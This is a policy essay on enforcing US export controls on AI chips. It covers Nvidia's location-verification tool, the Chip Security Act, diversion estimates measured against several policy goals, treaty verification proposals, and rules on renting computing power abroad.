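Nvidia has already built location-tracking software for its chips. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard, described an update that used signal delay to indicate which country a chip was in. At the time, Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but not released it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* later reported that the software also monitors power use and temperature, and that data centres could choose whether to use it.

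On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, which had been optional and is now called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia is also creating a national security team. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition for cloud companies in that region that want official partner status.

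Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses signal delay and server data to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those chips are a small part of the market, since Nvidia sold millions in 2024 alone.

The announced requirement is well aimed, because a neocloud such as Megaspeed can plausibly order thousands of chips. But a false customer could avoid it by claiming to be a manufacturer or a research company. The requirement also leaves Nvidia to judge its own customers. Nvidia has a reason to stop diversion, which might bring stricter rules, but also a reason to accept a good customer's explanation for missing chips. BIS or an independent auditor would need to see the results to know how Nvidia was handling them.

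### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make tracking compulsory. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as requiring location verification for exported AI chips. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is looser. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose signal delay, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" or another method.

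Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners could move things before the inspector arrived. The criticism is fair, especially since the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared for inspections in advance. The quoted wording does not prevent surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its own rules. Commerce is also free to choose inspections because they are familiar, and this could repeat the experience with high-performance computers if Congress does not pay for enough inspectors.

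The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, the association and other industry groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded differently in private, reacting to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

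Foster's account comes from one side, but Nvidia's actions support it, since a company that requires foreign customers to use location software evidently thinks it can work. Calling the software "untested" is more defensible, because running it with cooperative customers does not show how it would perform against a well-funded smuggler. A public trial in which experts tried to fool it would be valuable. The objection is also weaker against the committee's text than against a strict signal-delay requirement, because under that text Commerce can require only feasible techniques.

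Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors" and "kill switches" as permanent flaws that hackers could exploit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A location check requires neither. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the check would only confirm a chip's approximate region, and that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power use. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and Foster now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Nvidia's objection applies better to that bill, because a fault in the licensing system could shut down an honest customer's data centre, whereas a faulty location check would only lead to questions.

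Even if the technology is safe, tracking could still reduce sales. Transformer notes that foreign governments might distrust tracked chips and buy from other countries. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking in the H20. But for now, buyers outside China have few equally good alternatives to Nvidia's best chips, so most would probably accept a check that revealed only a rough location.

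The bill's best chance this year is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to it, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

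Scott's support makes the Chip Security Act more likely to be in the final text, which Congress was expected to release in December, but the act's supporters were still trying to get it included on 3 December. If the act becomes law this month with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

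## How much diversion different goals can tolerate

Even a good tracking system will miss some chips. The sixth premise is that too few chips will still get through to defeat the purpose of the controls, so whether it holds depends on that purpose. A few dozen missing chips would barely change China's total computing power, but they may be all that one military laboratory needs. The examples below use invented targets, and different targets would give different answers.

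### Limiting a rival's total computing power

Suppose the United States wanted China to have no more than half the AI computing power at the end of 2025 that it would have had without controls. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If China would otherwise have owned a fifth of them, or 4 million, the limit is 2 million. Legal imports and Chinese factories had supplied about 1.2 million, so the goal could still be met with up to about 800,000 diverted H100-equivalents.

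Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 is within that limit, though the top of its range is twice the limit. A stricter target of 1.5 million would have allowed smuggling of only 300,000, and the actual amount almost certainly exceeded that.

Sellers could plausibly help keep diversion below the looser limit, because the largest orders matter most. Suppose half of all diverted computing power goes through orders big enough to attract attention, and sellers and inspectors stop four-fifths of that half. Diversion would fall from 660,000 to about 400,000 even if they caught none of the small orders. But a thousand small orders, for ten B200 servers each, would still bring in 80,000 chips, equal to about 200,000 H100s.

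Judging success also requires a reliable estimate of China's total. The China AI Power Report Act, a Senate bill introduced in August 2026, would require the Commerce and State Departments to report annually for three years on China's chips, data centres and computing capacity, and on attempts to evade the controls, according to Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). These reports would be a better guide to whether this goal is being met than the number of prosecutions.

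### Keeping chips from one military user

Suppose a Chinese military institute wants to run an existing AI model to analyse satellite images and needs only 64 chips, or eight servers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. If enforcement had stopped 99% of them, the remaining 2,800 would still have been about 44 times what the institute needed.

Higher prices would not help much either. Eight servers at $400,000 each cost $3.2 million, and a military that wanted them could afford three times that. The institute also doesn't need a foreign seller. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so it can buy from a local vendor several steps removed from any company BIS can penalise.

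Sellers can refuse orders that name the institute or one of its known fronts, which takes little effort and is worth doing, but they cannot keep diversion low enough to stop the institute from getting 64 chips. A military programme that wanted to train its own large models would need far more chips and would be easier to obstruct.

### Stopping a small group from building a large cluster

Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The table below assumes that each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers, and runs for 100 days. It also assumes that each server costs $400,000 and each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts. Many real runs are less efficient and would need more chips.

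| Size of training run | H100s | Eight-chip servers | Cost of servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 120 | 15 | $6 million | 0.2 MW |
| 4 × 10^24, roughly the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 | 460 | 58 | $23 million | 0.7 MW |
| 10^25, above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk | 1,160 | 145 | $58 million | 1.7 MW |
| 10^26 | 11,600 | 1,450 | $580 million | 17 MW |

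If the aim is to stop a criminal or terrorist group from carrying out a run of 10^26 operations, the limit is about 11,600 chips in that group's possession. Chips diverted to others count toward this limit only if the group can buy them.

Seller-based enforcement suits this goal best. Suppose the group hides its purchases by ordering ten servers at a time, and each order has an independent 5% chance of exposing the group. The largest run in the table would take 145 orders, which makes the chance of exposure more than 99.9%. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take only six orders, for a 26% chance. Weak checks can therefore stop the group from building a very large cluster, but are unlikely to stop it from building a modest one.

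The main danger is that the group may not need its own cluster. Ansari describes "compute structuring", in which a customer splits a training run among several cloud providers so that none sees the whole. In theory, a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by splitting it into 58 separate jobs. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest projects.

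Better algorithms will also make a given number of chips more dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then two years from now a group would need only 2,900 H100s to do what takes 11,600 today.

### Verifying an international limit

A strict international limit on AI development could tolerate almost as little diversion as the attempt to deny chips to one military institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

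At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden stock of 120 could do so in 100 days. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents remained outside the system, they could support 5,500 of these 100-day runs at once.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a large training run might be split across several hidden sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each. They therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

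Sellers could not keep diversion below 120 chips. If their own government broke the treaty, it could also order them to falsify their records. A treaty with a higher limit of 10^26 operations would be easier to verify, because a violator would need about 11,600 hidden chips instead of 120. But Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

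Export controls could still make a treaty easier to negotiate and verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer governments have to take part in the inspections if the controls keep most chips in a few countries.

### Proposals that depend on knowing where chips are

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good compliance record could be exempt if they told the authorities about every resale or relocation. More officers would check these records against the chips actually present, with the help of tamper-evident cameras. Officials would also verify the disposal of chips declared broken or obsolete, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

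The exemption is a weak point. A large server builder would be a natural candidate for it, but in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege that insiders at a server builder recruited the false customer. A resale notice would have named Company-1 as the owner, which was true on the day of delivery, so it would have helped only if an officer later checked whether the servers were still there.

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with keeping chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain a superpower, they rely instead on the threat that rivals will sabotage a project that endangers them. They also propose chips that can detect their location and switch themselves off, but say these features are "not intended to achieve perfect security". That is reasonable for their purpose, because a system that misses one chip in a hundred can still stop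 a small group from collecting 11,600. It could not verify a treaty that 120 hidden chips would defeat.

They also think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, while Scher and Thiergart think finding them may be difficult. The disagreement is partly about size. A new 17-megawatt site needs a substantial power connection and cooling equipment, but 120 chips would fit in a corner of an existing data centre.

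*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could pause AI development worldwide. Chip manufacturers would report their production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Each advanced chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central register would record its owners, transfers and declared use. Customs officers would seize unregistered chips, and uncooperative owners could lose firmware updates or even electricity.

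This would give investigators a much better starting point than invoices scattered across several countries, but someone would still have to check the register against the chips themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that factories make millions of portable chips a year, and that without routine checks the system may become "symbolic rather than operational".

Ansari argues that export controls rely on abilities they do not give governments. These include tracking chips after a sale and stopping a barred company from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The criticism is largely right, although BIS has since begun to address renting. It matters less if the aim is only to reduce China's total computing power, since controls can do that without BIS knowing where every chip is, whereas a treaty could not work without that knowledge.

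The tools also differ in how soon they could be ready. Ansari considers physical inspection possible now and a chip register possible after some engineering work. Hardware that measures how much computation a chip has done, which would be more useful for a treaty, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

### Chips sold before the register began

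A register that begins at the factory omits every chip already shipped. Scher and Thiergart would therefore start with a count of existing chips, based on inspections and owners' declarations. Scher and colleagues would add supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Much of this count would be easy because the five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Officials could find about 14 million H100-equivalents by working with those five companies. The other 6 million or so are much more scattered. If officials missed 5% of those, about 290,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted. These would probably include most smuggled chips, whose owners have the strongest reason not to declare them.

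New chip production will make past diversion less important for only some goals. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, chips made by the end of 2025 would provide at most an eighth of it by the end of 2028. Chips already diverted would then matter less to China's relative position. But 120 old H100s could still exceed a treaty limit, and most H100s will probably run for years.

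Without verified disposal, a dishonest owner could also report a working chip as broken and sell it. In the American supercomputing centre described earlier, about 0.45% of chips needed replacing each year. At that rate, owners of 20 million H100-equivalents would retire about 90,000 a year through faults alone.

### Renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies can obtain a great deal of computing power by renting chips abroad, without diverting any. ChinaTalk estimated their total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.9 million. The difference suggests they rent roughly 900,000 abroad, more than the central estimate for smuggling. This figure is very rough, because the two estimates use different methods and ChinaTalk's range starts at 1.8 million. But if it is right, rented chips put China above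 the 2 million target in the first example even though smuggling stayed within its limit.

Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Until November 2026, US rules mostly did not restrict these rentals. In May, BIS (2026) said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed its rules were "not required to cease" their existing activities.

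The November rule is stricter. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS will add together the computing power of linked data centres when it applies the rule's threshold of about 760 H200s. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Nvidia has warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

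The threshold should prevent very large training runs at any one site but not smaller ones. At the speed assumed above, 760 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations but could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A company could also rent from several unconnected operators, each below the threshold.

Congress has not yet passed a law on remote access. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access, but ABC News listed no Senate vote by mid-November. A law would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a BIS rule. The Cloud Security Act, a weaker bill that two House members introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Honest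 providers might find that useful, but providers that depend on Chinese customers have little reason to report them. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

### Licensed and Chinese chips

Licensed sales could have added more computing power than smuggling. If all 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 were H200s and reached China, they alone would exceed the 800,000 diverted chips allowed in the first example. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Licensed sales are small for now, but either government could quickly increase them.

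BIS at least knows who receives these chips. The January rule, as printed in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list any remote users located in China, Russia or six other countries, or with a parent company based there. The list may go out of date, and a Chinese buyer can conceal a customer, but BIS has no such list for smuggled chips.

Export controls that work through American sellers and licences can't restrict Chinese-made chips. These chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, although this may be partly because so few Nvidia chips were legally available. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas and another that domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs. Both could be right, since the first concerns the machines that make chips and the second the chips themselves. China might be able to design good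 chips but struggle to make enough of them.

Strict enforcement could also lead Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips, which would help fund their improvement. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, while lenient ones allow evasion to continue. But Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports show that it has its own reasons to support domestic chips, so tolerating smuggling probably wouldn't end that support.

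### Do these alternatives make enforcement pointless?

Pursuing a reseller in Kuala Lumpur would probably reduce the total number of AI chips China can use, although sceptics can reasonably question why BIS should do so when Chinese companies can rent the same chips nearby. The total would not change if buyers replaced every smuggled chip they lost with a rented one. In a shortage, though, buyers are likely to use every source they can find, so closing one should reduce the total by at least some of what it supplied.

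Defenders of enforcement reply that rented and licensed computing power can be monitored and cut off. A company that smuggles in 10,000 chips and uses them for five years gets 50,000 chip-years of computing. If it instead rents 10,000 chips and the operator ends the contract after six months, it gets 5,000 chip-years. Licensed chips are somewhere in between, because BIS can refuse to approve more of them but cannot easily take back those already in China.

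Cutting off a customer works only if it happens before the customer finishes training its model. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 rented H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 116 days, and the customer would keep the finished model. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026.

Faster detection is technically possible because cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Political hesitation may be a bigger problem. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

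Controls on renting chips also depend on controls on selling them, because BIS can monitor a cloud company only if it knows the company has the chips. If resellers supply thousands of servers to unvetted operators, Chinese customers can move to those operators when better-known ones turn them away. Enforcement against resellers is therefore more useful when the government also supervises remote access, which BIS has only just begun to do.

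The sceptics' case is stronger for the military institute, which could buy 64 Chinese chips if it could not get Nvidia's, than for a small group that wants 11,600 chips. Such a group is unlikely to get a licence or to find a reputable cloud company that will rent it that many chips without asking questions, so it may have to rely on a careless reseller.
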